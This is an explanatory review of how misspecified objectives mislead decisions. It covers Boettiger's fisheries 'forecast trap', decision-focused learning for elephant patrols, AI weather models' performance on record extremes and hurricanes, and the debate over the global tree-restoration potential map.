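Boettiger worked out the best fishing plan according to each model, then tried both plans on the five simulated species. Under model A's plan, bass and cormorants declined steadily, as model A predicted, and the plan achieved only 38% of the best possible value. Model B's plan achieved almost the full value, even though the model predicted too many bass and too few cormorants, and the actual numbers fell well outside its predicted range.

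The likely cause is model A's figures for herring growth, which were less accurate than the rest of the model because nobody counted the herring. Model A ranked its own plan above model B's, even though model B's plan was worth more than twice as much. Its predictions must therefore have been badly wrong either about the herring catch or about how the predators would do under a different plan. Counts of bass and cormorants under model A's own plan could not reveal either mistake.

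### A single fish stock

The second simulation is simple enough to show exactly what goes wrong. It has only one species. Each year, the manager measures the stock and then sets the catch. The objective is the total catch over time, with a discount factor of 0.99.

The manager has two versions of the growth model from the first section, rX(1 − X/K). An earlier manuscript of the paper, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), gives r = 0.5 and K = 10 for the slow-growth model and r = 2 and K = 16 for the fast-growth model. Neither model matches the simulated fish population, which grows by 0.002X⁴(1 − X/10), with some random variation, when X units remain after the harvest.

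| Fish left in the water | Slow-growth model | Fast-growth model | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |

The slow-growth model is much closer to the truth in every row. Boettiger confirmed this with a proper scoring rule, which is a way of marking forecasts so that none can beat the true process on average. The rule was

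score = −(μ − x)²/σ² − log σ,

where μ is the forecast, σ is the uncertainty that the model attaches to it, and x is what happened. The first term penalises misses, especially confident ones, and the second penalises vagueness. Suppose 8 units remain and the stock grows to 9.6. The fast-growth model forecasts 16 with an uncertainty of about 0.8, and scores −64. The slow-growth model forecasts 8.8 with an uncertainty of about 0.66, and scores −1. In 100 simulated runs of 100 years each, the slow-growth model scored better both with and without fishing.

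Boettiger used stochastic dynamic programming to turn each model into catch limits. This method uses the model's probabilities for next year's stock, given this year's stock and catch, to find the catch at each stock size that leads to the highest expected long-run total catch. The resulting policy is the best possible if the model is right, so the decision method can't be the cause of a bad result.

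The best policy for this problem is constant escapement, which means leaving the same stock after every harvest, at roughly the size where growth peaks. Growth in the slow-growth model peaks at a stock of 5 units, so that model's policy leaves about 5. Growth in the fast-growth model peaks at 8, as real growth does. The fast-growth model therefore produces the right policy, even though it overestimates growth at that stock size almost fivefold, because the policy depends on the stock size at which growth peaks and hardly at all on the amount of growth there.

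In the simulations, the fast-growth policy left more fish in the water and earned substantially more. It earned more because, as the table shows, a stock held at 8 units yields about 1.6 units a year, while one held at 5 yields about 0.6. Fishing the stock down from 8 to 5 brings in 3 extra units once but then lowers the catch by about 1 unit a year, so the gain is offset after about three years.

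### Why the manager does not notice

A manager who follows the slow-growth model sees a small stock and poor catches, both of which the model predicts. The manager concludes that these fish are naturally unproductive, when overfishing has made them so. The manager could discover that growth rises between 5 and 8 units only by leaving more fish in the water than the model's recommended harvest would.

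Boettiger writes that stock sizes and catches consistently match the slow-growth model's predictions, but judging by the 2021 numbers, the match seems less close. The model predicts an average catch of about 1.25 units a year at a stock of 5, and the real average would be about half that. Random variation would hide the gap in most single years, but probably not over ten. The obvious correction would be to lower r until the predicted catch fits, but that leaves the peak at K/2, which is still 5. The manager would therefore keep overfishing, even with a more accurate model.

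### When learning makes things worse

The regular updating in adaptive management did not solve this problem when Boettiger tested it. He gave a simulated manager both models and a starting belief of 99% in the fast-growth one. After a single observation, the manager was almost certain that the slow-growth model was right. In the example above, the fast-growth model forecasts 16 units and the manager finds 9.6. The model gives that result a probability of far less than one in a billion, which is low enough to outweigh a 99% prior belief in the model.

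A manager who ignored the data and kept the original belief had more fish and larger catches than one who learned from the data. The value of information, which is the expected result with the information minus the expected result without it, was therefore negative. When managers calculate this value from their own beliefs, it cannot be negative, because they can always ignore what they learn. Boettiger instead measured results in a simulated world that matched neither of the manager's models.

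Learning did a lot of harm on any of the reported figures, but the size of the loss is less certain. Boettiger's 2022 text gives −58% for the two-model case and −32% for a wider set of 42 models, both compared with using the fast-growth model alone. These are probably losses of 58% and 32%, since the same text reports that the wider set did slightly better. The 2021 manuscript reports that the two-model manager earned 31% of what the fast-growth model would have earned, a loss of 69%.

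The 42 models differed in r and K, but growth peaked at K/2 in all of them. The real stock stops growing at 10 units, so a model that fits the data needs a K of about 10, which puts its peak near 5. A peak at 8 would require a K of 16, which does not fit the data. Collecting more data cannot solve this problem, but using a differently shaped curve could.

The comparison favours the manager who did not learn, because Boettiger knew which model would do best and set the initial belief in that model at 99%. A real manager would have no reason to start with that belief. The test shows that learning can lead a manager away from a good policy, but not that agencies should ignore their surveys.

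### How common the trap is

The 2021 manuscript gives two conditions for the trap: the real process is not among the candidate models, and the policy that is best for the real process can also be best under a wrong model. These conditions make the trap possible but do not guarantee it.

Ecologists can assume that the first condition holds, since no model includes everything in an ecosystem. Boettiger argues that the second is common too. Good policies are often simple, and agencies can usually choose from only a few actions, so many wrong models will recommend the best action. The trap should therefore be more likely where an ecosystem is complex, people can observe only part of it, and managers have few options. Most conservation work fits that description. However, two simulations cannot show how often the trap occurs, and Boettiger accepts that better forecasts often lead to better decisions.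 Boettiger adds in the manuscript that machine learning may make the problem more acute, because accurate forecasts can persuade people to use a model that nobody can interpret.

Experiments on living organisms support part of this argument. In *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024), Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues used daily counts that researchers had made over 19 days in 110 laboratory ecosystems, each with three to five species of single-celled animals. For each ecosystem, they found 500 versions of a standard model that fitted the counts about equally well. They then simulated a manager suppressing one species and checked whether each version predicted an increase or a decrease in each of the others. For 91% of the simulated interventions, fewer than 85% of the versions gave the same prediction. A manager who used only the best-fitting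 version would have seen a definite prediction and no sign that other versions, which fitted almost as well, predicted the opposite.

Woodstock and Harris (2025), in *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, object that the equations were too simple. The equations leave out well-known limits on predation, such as prey hiding and predators getting full. They also point to ecosystem models that have passed expert review and now inform real catch advice, including limits for menhaden, a small fish that many Atlantic predators eat. In a reply later that year, *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes‐Smith and colleagues (2025) stood by their findings. Their experiment is good evidence that a model's fit to past data does not settle which action to take. But the models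 also forecast badly, so the experiment is not an example of the forecast trap itself. None of the 50 best versions for any ecosystem predicted every species' final count to within 25%.

Forecasts are safer when the manager's decision does not affect the thing forecast. *Ecological forecasts for marine resource management during climate extremes* reports useful predictions up to 12 months ahead for tools that help keep whales out of fishing gear and reduce the accidental capture of sea turtles. These tools rely on ocean temperature, which closing a fishery does not change, so a bad decision cannot make the forecast behind it come true the way one did for the bass and cormorants.

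### Wider models, experiments and cautious rules

Boettiger's main remedy is to consider a broader range of models and keep using them, rather than keeping only the best forecasters. Managers can then look for a policy that does acceptably under all of them. Many fisheries agencies already use simulations this way, a practice called management strategy evaluation. If both growth models had been kept, for example, a cautious manager might have left more than 5 units in the water. This works only if the range includes a model that leads towards the better policy.

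Managers can also experiment with actions that none of their models recommends. If the manager cut the catch until the stock reached 8 units, growth would be twice what the slow-growth model predicts. But the experiment requires several years of reduced fishing, which a fleet may not accept based only on a suspicion. Boettiger does not recommend experimenting in every case.

A third option is to manage without forecasts. A manager could raise the catch slightly whenever the stock has grown and otherwise lower it, a rule Boettiger calls robust but not optimal. The fishery programs described earlier also learned policies without learning to predict the stock, but people had to choose the simulators, and choosing only those that forecast best could reintroduce the trap.

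How managers handle measurement error also matters. Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018), in *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, compared three decision methods that used the same population model. One set constant escapement as if each survey were exact. Another followed common practice and took 80% of the catch that the maximum-sustainable-yield rule would allow. With moderate survey errors, neither reliably prevented collapses. The third treated the stock size as uncertain and estimated it from each new survey together with earlier surveys and catches. It avoided overfishing and earned more without a better population model.

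### Training a forecast on the decision

Developers can also change what a forecasting model is trained to do. In decision-focused learning, the loss function measures how much worse the decision based on a forecast turns out than the best possible decision. Even a large forecast error adds nothing to the loss if it doesn't change the decision, while a small error near a threshold can add a lot.

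*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a condition x, such as the weather. The straight line that best fits the cost data predicts equal costs at x = 4, so a planner using it would switch routes there, but the right place to switch is near x = 1. A line that fits worse overall but predicts equal costs near x = 1 leads to nearly perfect decisions.

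*Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to anti-poaching patrols, using GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Namibia's Etosha National Park. A neural network predicts how many elephants are in each square of a map, and a ranger plans patrols from the prediction. Simulated poachers know where the elephants really are, see the patrol plan, and strike where they expect to gain most. The ranger loses points for unguarded elephants and gains points for catching poachers.

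A network trained only for accuracy had an average error of 0.110, and its patrols scored −0.831. The researchers trained another network alternately on accuracy and on patrol results, keeping a new version only if its patrols did better on data set aside for checking. Its average error was 0.458, about four times as large, but its patrols scored better, at −0.173. Average error counts every misplaced elephant equally, while the patrol score depends on whether the mistake leaves animals unguarded. A perfect map would still have produced the best patrols in this game, but when every option is imperfect, as in the fish example, choosing the most accurate one can lead to worse results.

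The gain may be smaller elsewhere. In a similar game about guarding Manhattan subway stations, the same method reduced losses by only about 8%. The poachers were also simulated, and real poachers rarely know where every elephant is. A network trained for patrols would estimate elephant numbers poorly, so an agency might need a separate model for each decision.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* that decision-focused training has the advantage over ordinary fitting when every candidate model is clearly wrong, but that ordinary fitting can do better when one is nearly right. The forecast trap arises when the true process is missing from the candidate models, so decision-focused training should suit the cases where the trap is a danger. However, it can be unstable. When Handina and colleagues trained a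 network directly on patrol results without the alternation, its score varied widely between runs. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) found in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* that adding some training on accuracy makes the process steadier.

Management plans are harder to score on past data for fisheries than for elephant patrols. Patrols in this game do not move the elephants, so researchers can calculate how any patrol plan would have scored. Catches change the stock, and the records contain only the catches that fleets took. To score any other catch, developers need a simulator, which is itself a model that may be wrong. *DT^2* (2026) proposes training simulators to rank a set of candidate policies correctly. By that standard, Boettiger's fast-growth model would be better than the slow-growth one, since it correctly ranks leaving 8 units above leaving 5. But a manager who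 had always left 5 would have no data to confirm this ranking.

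## Do AI weather models miss extremes because of what they are trained to do?

Developers of AI weather models usually train them to minimize the average error across all places and days. A model can have a very low average error and still forecast poorly on the few days when dangerous weather makes warnings necessary. The first AI weather models tended to underestimate the severity of record heat, cold and wind. Researchers disagree about the cause, which could be the loss function, a lack of extreme weather in the training data, or the way people tested the models.

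### AI in forecasting offices

ECMWF uses its AIFS AI models, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began working with Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones during the 2025 Atlantic season. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that other tropical cyclone centres have adopted it too. Storm warnings and evacuations therefore already depend partly on AI.

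Flood, fire and heat warnings are based on forecasts of rain, wind and temperature, as are decisions such as lowering a reservoir before a storm. How much AI contributes to these is hard to determine, because forecasters combine several models, correct them statistically and add their own judgement. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasting centres are beginning to include AI models among those they combine.

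### Why squared error leads to the average

Suppose there is an 80% chance that Thursday will reach 35 °C and a 20% chance that it will reach 43 °C. A deterministic model has to give one number, f. If its loss function is squared error, training pushes it towards the f that makes this expression smallest:

0.8 × (35 − f)² + 0.2 × (43 − f)²

The expected squared error is smallest when f is the average outcome, 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 43 = 36.6 °C. It is then 10.2, compared with 12.8 for a forecast of 35 °C and 21.8 for a forecast of 40 °C. Forecasting the average minimizes the expected squared error for any set of outcomes, because that error equals the variance of the outcomes, which the model cannot change, plus the squared distance between f and their average.

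In this example, the forecast is 36.6 °C, a temperature that will not occur. A weather service that issues heat warnings when the forecast reaches 40 °C will never issue one on such days, although one in five reaches 43 °C. The forecast passes 40 °C only when the chance of the hotter outcome is above 62.5%. Averaging also blurs maps. If a storm could pass north or south of a city, the average is a broad, weak storm over both areas.

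The average may be the right number for estimating a month's electricity demand. For heat warnings, squared error is a misspecified objective because it ranks a forecast that can never trigger a warning above forecasts that can. An agency could compensate by lowering its trigger to 36 °C, but it would then also issue warnings on days when 36.6 °C was the only likely temperature, because a single number doesn't distinguish those days from days when 36.6 °C is the average of milder and hotter possibilities.

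A probabilistic forecast directly gives the chance of a very hot day, such as 20%, which an agency can use to decide whether to open cooling centres. If opening them costs 1 unit and avoids a loss of 10 units on a very hot day, the agency should open them whenever the chance of such a day is above 10%.

One way to get such a forecast is to train an ensemble on the CRPS, as ECMWF does for AIFS ENS. For an ensemble, this score is

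average distance from the members to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two members.

In the example, an ensemble with 80% of its members at 35 °C and 20% at 43 °C has an average CRPS of 1.28, where lower is better. The best single value, 35 °C, averages 1.6, and the mean, 36.6 °C, averages 2.56. So training on the CRPS rewards a model for keeping the hot members. GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, instead uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a possible state of the atmosphere.

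### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics model. The physics model calculates the weather from equations for the motion of the atmosphere.

They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind speed in one square of the map went beyond its most extreme value for that calendar month in 1979–2017, the period that supplied almost all the AI models' training data. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can produce thousands of records because it covers many squares and lasts for days.

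Over all days in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than the physics model. For record-breaking weather, however, the physics model did better at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), with the widest gap in the first few days. Results for 2018 were similar. The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, while the physics model's errors grew much less.

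Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI models cannot extrapolate well. They argue that a neural network interpolates between weather patterns from its training period, so its forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme value in the data. Physical equations have no such cap. The failure would then be a case of distribution shift. The researchers also note that deterministic models smooth out sharp peaks because they forecast an average. But they expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with record events, because those models learn from the same historical data.

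### Hurricanes withheld from training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly by controlling a model's training data. They trained FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which roughly meant all storms of Category 3 and above. This was a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed a random quarter but kept the strong storms.

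They then ran forecasts of 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The versions trained on all the data and on the random three quarters both forecast the storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. In the version trained without strong storms, intensification slowed sharply once the pressure neared 988 hectopascals, and pressure barely fell below 980, whereas real Category 5 storms in this data set go below 970. When this version started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

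Every version used the same loss function, so it cannot explain the difference between them. This is the clearest evidence that missing training data can cause an AI model to miss extremes. Standard accuracy scores did not reveal the problem, because all the versions did about equally well on global weather overall.

Other versions were trained without strong storms from just one ocean. The version without strong storms from the western Pacific could still forecast some there, apparently by learning from storms elsewhere, and for 3 of 13 storms it did about as well as the full version. Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, the subject of *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, may be a similar case. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted it well and suggest that similar weather in other regions may have helped. Forecasting a local record is therefore an easier test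 than forecasting a storm stronger than any in the training data.

### Judging only the days that turned out hot

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison measured errors only on records that occurred, which can mislead. Suppose the Thursday example happens 100 times, with 20 days reaching 43 °C and 80 reaching 35 °C. The table gives each forecast's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) and its Brier score for passing 40 °C. The Brier score is the average of (forecast chance − result)², where the result is 1 if the day passes 40 °C and 0 otherwise. Lower is better in every column.

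| Forecast | Typical error, 20 hot days (°C) | Typical error, all 100 days (°C) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 36.6 °C | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0.20 |
| 43 °C on 20 days chosen at random, otherwise 35 °C | 7.2 | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| Always 43 °C | 0 | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| A 20% chance of 43 °C every day (errors use its average) | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0.16 |

Judged on the hot days alone, the forecast that always gives 43 °C scores best, even though it is useless. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only on extreme events, a forecaster can appear skilled by always predicting extremes. The Brier score also includes the other 80 days, so it penalizes false alarms and ranks the forecast that gives the true 20% chance first.

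Selecting extreme days also makes errors appear larger for more extreme records. If a forecast correctly gives the average as 37 °C, it will be 4, 6 and 8 °C too low on days that reach 41, 43 and 45 °C. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pattern Zhang and colleagues found is therefore not enough to show that AI forecasts have a cap.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, so they also compared how often each model forecast records with how often records occurred, and looked separately at cases where both GraphCast and the physics model forecast a record. The physics model still performed better.

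Averaging can also explain only part of their result: why AI models forecast too few records, but not why the physics model had smaller errors on them. In the table, the forecast that gives 43 °C on random days behaves like a single run of a physics model with the same information as the other forecasts. It triggers some correct warnings, which the constant 36.6 °C forecast never does, but its typical error on hot days is larger. To have smaller errors on records, the physics model must have had better information about them, leaned towards extremes, or benefited from the choice of reference data.

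The choice of reference data matters a great deal. Thermometers don't cover every square of the map, so researchers use reconstructions that combine observations with a physics model. These include ERA5, a long historical record, and ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which its forecasts start. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the AI models against ERA5 and the physics model against the operational analysis.

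Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored the 2020 forecasts on a coarser map, using the same reference for all the models. All three AI models had smaller errors than the physics model on ERA5 heat and cold records two days ahead when ERA5 was the reference, but the physics model had the smallest errors when the operational analysis was the reference. The temperature ranking is therefore uncertain, because neither data set is an exact record of the weather. The physics model had smaller errors on observed wind records with either reference, so the wind result is more stable.

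In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) asked how useful deterministic forecasts would be to someone who knew what usually followed them. For each model and place, they used the outcomes in 2020 to convert forecast values into probabilities, so a forecast of 36.6 °C could become a 20% chance of 43 °C. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi gave more information about extremes than the physics model in most settings, including at record levels. The researchers fitted the conversion to the same year they scored, so the result shows the forecasts' potential value rather than what a weather service would have achieved.

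### Probabilistic models on record heat

Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to struggle too, and Wessel and colleagues published a test of this in October 2026. They compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The test covered temperatures over land in 2022, at lead times from 12 hours to five days, and used the operational analysis as the main reference.

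Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records exceeded the forecasts of every member of the physics ensemble. The share was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every physics member had forecast both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the observed one.

These shares count only records that happened, so they have the same weakness as the hot-day column in the table. An ensemble with one member that always forecast absurdly high temperatures would never miss a record. Wessel and colleagues also used scores that include all days. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. WeatherNext 2 also forecast records about as often as they occurred, so its better score did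 not come from forecasting too many. Records occurred about one and a half times as often as the physics ensemble forecast.

But weather services rarely use a raw physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, which shifts the ensemble and adjusts its spread based on its errors in earlier years. The share of records above every member then fell to 9–16%, as low as for the AI models. The corrected ensemble predicted records too often, though, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the raw ensemble's. So the AI models kept an advantage, but a smaller one than the comparison with the raw ensemble suggests.

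The choice of reference data also affected this study's results. In 2022, the operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When the researchers used ERA5 as the reference, the two AI models lost much of their advantage, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score at some lead times.

Wessel and colleagues then tested the forecasts against temperatures from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models' Brier scores for records were again better than the physics ensemble's, by 7% to 19%. But about half of the station records were still higher than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. One likely reason is that each square of the forecast map is about 28 kilometres across, and a thermometer in a hot valley can read well above the average for its square. Anyone issuing a warning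 for a particular town would still need to correct for this.

Another limitation is that the study defined records relative to 1979–2017, while the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues. Some of the records were therefore probably within the range of its training data.

### Deeper records, cold and wind

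Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided that problem by defining records relative to 1979–2021. They tested forecasts of heat, cold and wind in 2022 from four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, at two to ten days ahead. They also measured how far each new value went past the old record, in units of the usual year-to-year variation in that place's extreme for that month.

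Their main score is a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the record. It first replaces every forecast or observed value short of the record with the record. If the record is 40 °C, forecasts of 25 °C and 39 °C both become 40 °C, while forecasts of 41 °C and 43 °C are unchanged. Days when no record is broken stay in the average, so false alarms make the score worse.

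With ERA5 as the reference, all four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time. Two days ahead, their scores were 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

For heat, the AI models' advantage grew as records were broken by wider margins. When the old record was exceeded by two units, their scores were 55% to 62% better at two days. This is the opposite of what a cap on AI forecasts would suggest, but the evidence is limited. Only 28 observations in the whole year exceeded the record by that much, and some probably came from the same heatwave. The physics ensemble also forecast heat records this large about eight times as often as they appeared in ERA5. That may partly be because the ensemble's climate differs from ERA5's, which would make the AI models look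 better because they were trained on ERA5.

Much of the gain for heat came from avoiding false alarms. In two-day forecasts of whether temperatures would pass the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage came from days when no record occurred. When records did occur, its full forecasts were about 3% worse than the physics ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is valuable because people may stop responding to warnings after too many of them, but it is different from predicting a disaster. For cold, the AI models also did better on the deepest records that occurred.

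Results for wind were mixed. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles scored 16% to 19% better than the physics ensemble at the old record, while the small version of GenCast scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two units past the record, WeatherNext 2 and one other model had fallen about 5% behind the physics ensemble.

### Why storms still come out too weak

Tropical cyclone forecasts show that a better loss function may not be enough to capture extremes. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic AI models on storms that reached hurricane strength. For 41 storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 forecast their locations more accurately than ECMWF's physics ensemble about 90% of the time. Yet both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast period, while the physics ensemble's average error stayed within 10%.

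The test included only storms that became hurricanes, so even a perfect ensemble would look somewhat weak on average. But the physics ensemble was tested on the same storms, so this selection does not explain the gap.

The more likely cause is the training data. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds because its grid squares are too large to capture a storm's peak. Both AI models trained first on ERA5 and then on the operational analysis, which has stronger storms, but their winds stayed closer to ERA5's. ERA5's winds are a proxy for real wind speeds, so a model that matched them perfectly would still forecast storms that are too weak.

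Alet and colleagues addressed this by changing what the model has to predict. They trained WeatherNext Cyclones on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which includes each storm's maximum wind, using the CRPS as the loss function for both. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the error in its three-day wind forecasts was about 7 kilometres an hour smaller than that of a specialised high-resolution US hurricane model. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for ECMWF's physics ensemble.

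Physics models remained useful. The National Hurricane Center averages several models to guide its forecasts, and Alet and colleagues simulated adding WeatherNext Cyclones to these averages. Adding it improved accuracy by an average of 28% for a storm's path and 6% for its strength. At longer lead times, the combined forecast of strength was better than the AI model's own. Combining the models works well partly because AI and physics models tend to make different mistakes.

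### How much of the failure came from the objective

For heat and cold, the training objective and the method of comparison probably explain most of the reported failure. If AI models missed record temperatures mainly because their training data lacked them, probabilistic models trained on much the same data should have failed too, but they generally beat the physics ensemble. The studies do not isolate the effect of the loss function, which would require changing it alone, because the newer models also differ in design and in the years they trained on.

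The case is weaker for wind. The physics model still had smaller errors on observed wind records with either reference, and some of the AI ensembles lost their lead on deep records. For cyclone strength, the main problem seems to be that the training data understate wind speeds. Sun and colleagues' result still holds for weather unlike anything in the training data. Wessel and colleagues accept that their findings do not rule out such limits, and suggest more experiments that withhold extreme events from training.

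The evidence on probabilistic models and record heat comes mainly from one year, 2022. The studies of record-breaking weather provide little evidence about rain. Zhang and colleagues left rainfall out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional errors. Biegert and colleagues included it, but only for deterministic models and with ERA5 as the reference. Results for rain would not carry over directly to floods, which also depend on which river basin the rain falls in and how wet the ground already is. Alet and colleagues list cyclone rainfall, storm surge and precise wind gusts as work still to do.

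Fire danger depends on heat, dry air and wind occurring together, and these studies did not score forecasts of that combination. The tests of record heat also did not measure whether better forecasts led to better warnings. As the fisheries examples showed, accuracy does not guarantee this.

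## Does predicted tree cover show where land should be restored?

A map of where trees could grow describes land as it might look without people, so nobody can check it the way a weather service checks a forecast, and readers can easily mistake it for a planting plan. In the best-known example, *The global tree restoration potential*, Bastin, Finegold and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict how much tree cover land can naturally support. They estimated that the world has room for another 0.9 billion hectares of tree canopy, which could store 205 billion tonnes of carbon. Other scientists objected that much of this land was savanna and grassland, where more trees would do harm.

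### From satellite pictures to 205 gigatonnes

The researchers used protected areas as the closest match to land without human influence. People looked at detailed images of 78,774 plots in these areas and recorded each plot's tree cover. Each plot measured half a hectare, according to *Trees against climate change*, an explainer from Crowther Lab, the ETH Zurich group behind the study. The researchers matched every plot with ten facts about its climate, soil and terrain, such as average temperature, yearly rainfall, how sandy the soil is and how deep the bedrock lies.

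They then trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each decision tree sorts the plots into groups with similar conditions and predicts the average tree cover of the group, and the method averages these predictions. On plots held back from training, the model explained about 71% of the variation in tree cover. The researchers applied it to all the world's land, in squares just under a kilometre wide, and worked out the headline figures in four steps:

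1. In today's climate, land could support 4.4 billion hectares of canopy.
2. Existing trees account for 2.8 billion hectares, which leaves 1.6 billion.
3. Leaving out cropland and cities reduces this to 0.9 billion.
4. Multiplying that area by the average carbon per hectare in each broad type of vegetation gives 205 gigatonnes.

Canopy here means the ground directly beneath tree crowns, so a hectare with 50% tree cover counts as half a hectare of canopy. The 0.9 billion hectares of new canopy would therefore be spread across about 1.7 billion hectares of land.

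### Where trees could grow and where they should

The model's objective was to match the tree cover recorded in protected areas, so its predictions don't show whether a place would benefit from more trees. Restoration aims to help damaged ecosystems recover, and a healthy ecosystem may have very few trees. A planner who picks sites by the gap between potential and present tree cover has a new objective, to add the most canopy. That objective is misspecified because it ranks turning an ancient grassland into a plantation above leaving it alone.

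Bastin and colleagues warned in their paper that restoration must not destroy native grasslands. In their October 2019 reply to critics, they wrote that the model shows where trees "can" exist and does not address what anyone should do.

But the researchers also presented the map in ways that encouraged people to read it as advice. The paper's title calls the gap "restoration potential", and the researchers used the map to assess the restoration pledges of 48 countries. They reported that over 43% of the countries had pledged to restore less than half of the area "available for restoration". By that standard, a country that decides to keep its savannas open looks unambitious. The team also built a planning tool linked to the map, according to Scientific American's *Massive Forest Restoration Could Greatly Slow Global Warming*.

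The publicity made stronger claims. CIRAD's *How trees could save the climate*, a press release from a French research centre involved in the study, said that an area the size of the United States was available for restoration. IISD (2019), which covers environmental policy, reported that scientists had identified nearly a billion hectares of "degraded land and forests". The model had no data on degradation and could only identify places with less tree cover than it predicted.

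### Why a savanna can look like a missing forest

A place can have fewer trees than its climate allows because people cut them down, or because fire and grazing animals have always kept it open. Veldman, Aleman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Comment on "The global tree restoration potential"* that the model does not distinguish between these causes. Where yearly rainfall is between about 500 and 2,500 millimetres, they write, any statistical prediction of tree cover has to include fire and large plant-eating animals, but the model's ten predictors include neither.

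In a hypothetical set of 100 protected plots with the same climate and soil, 50 are forest with 90% tree cover and 50 are savanna with 10%. A model that uses only climate and soil predicts the average, 50%, for all of them. On the resulting map, every savanna with 10% tree cover in those conditions seems to have room for another 40 percentage points, even though it already has as much tree cover as the protected savannas.

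The actual map contains errors that fit this pattern. Veldman and colleagues point out that it marks parts of protected areas, including Yellowstone National Park, as opportunities for more trees, even though the researchers used protected areas as their standard for natural tree cover. It also gives the western Llanos, a huge savanna in Colombia, a potential tree cover of 75% to 100%. The critics suspect that the nearest protected areas are in rainforest, so the model had mostly forest to learn from.

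Bastin and colleagues replied that protected areas have natural fires and large mammals, so the training data indirectly account for both. They added that they could not use fire as a predictor outside protected areas, because nobody can reliably tell natural fires from human-caused ones. The training plots do reflect natural fires and large mammals, but that does not solve the averaging problem in the example, where the data already included protected savannas.

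### How much carbon

The dispute over carbon was about both arithmetic and goals. Veldman and colleagues recalculated the estimate in two stages, using the original study's areas and carbon densities.

| Type of land | Original estimate (gigatonnes) | With corrected soil carbon | Leaving out places where planting does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical grassland and savanna | 53.5 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Northern (boreal) forest | 42.6 | 15.2 | 0 |
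| Tropical moist forest | 27.4 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| All land | 205 | 107 | 42 |

The first stage corrects the estimate of how much carbon new trees add to grassland. For tropical grassland, the original study counted 283 tonnes of carbon for each hectare of new canopy, including 84 tonnes in the soil. But grassland soil already holds a great deal of carbon before planting, and published field measurements put the average gain in soil carbon at about 12 tonnes a hectare in tropical grassland. In temperate grassland, the soil lost about 3 tonnes a hectare, while the original study had assumed a gain of 74.

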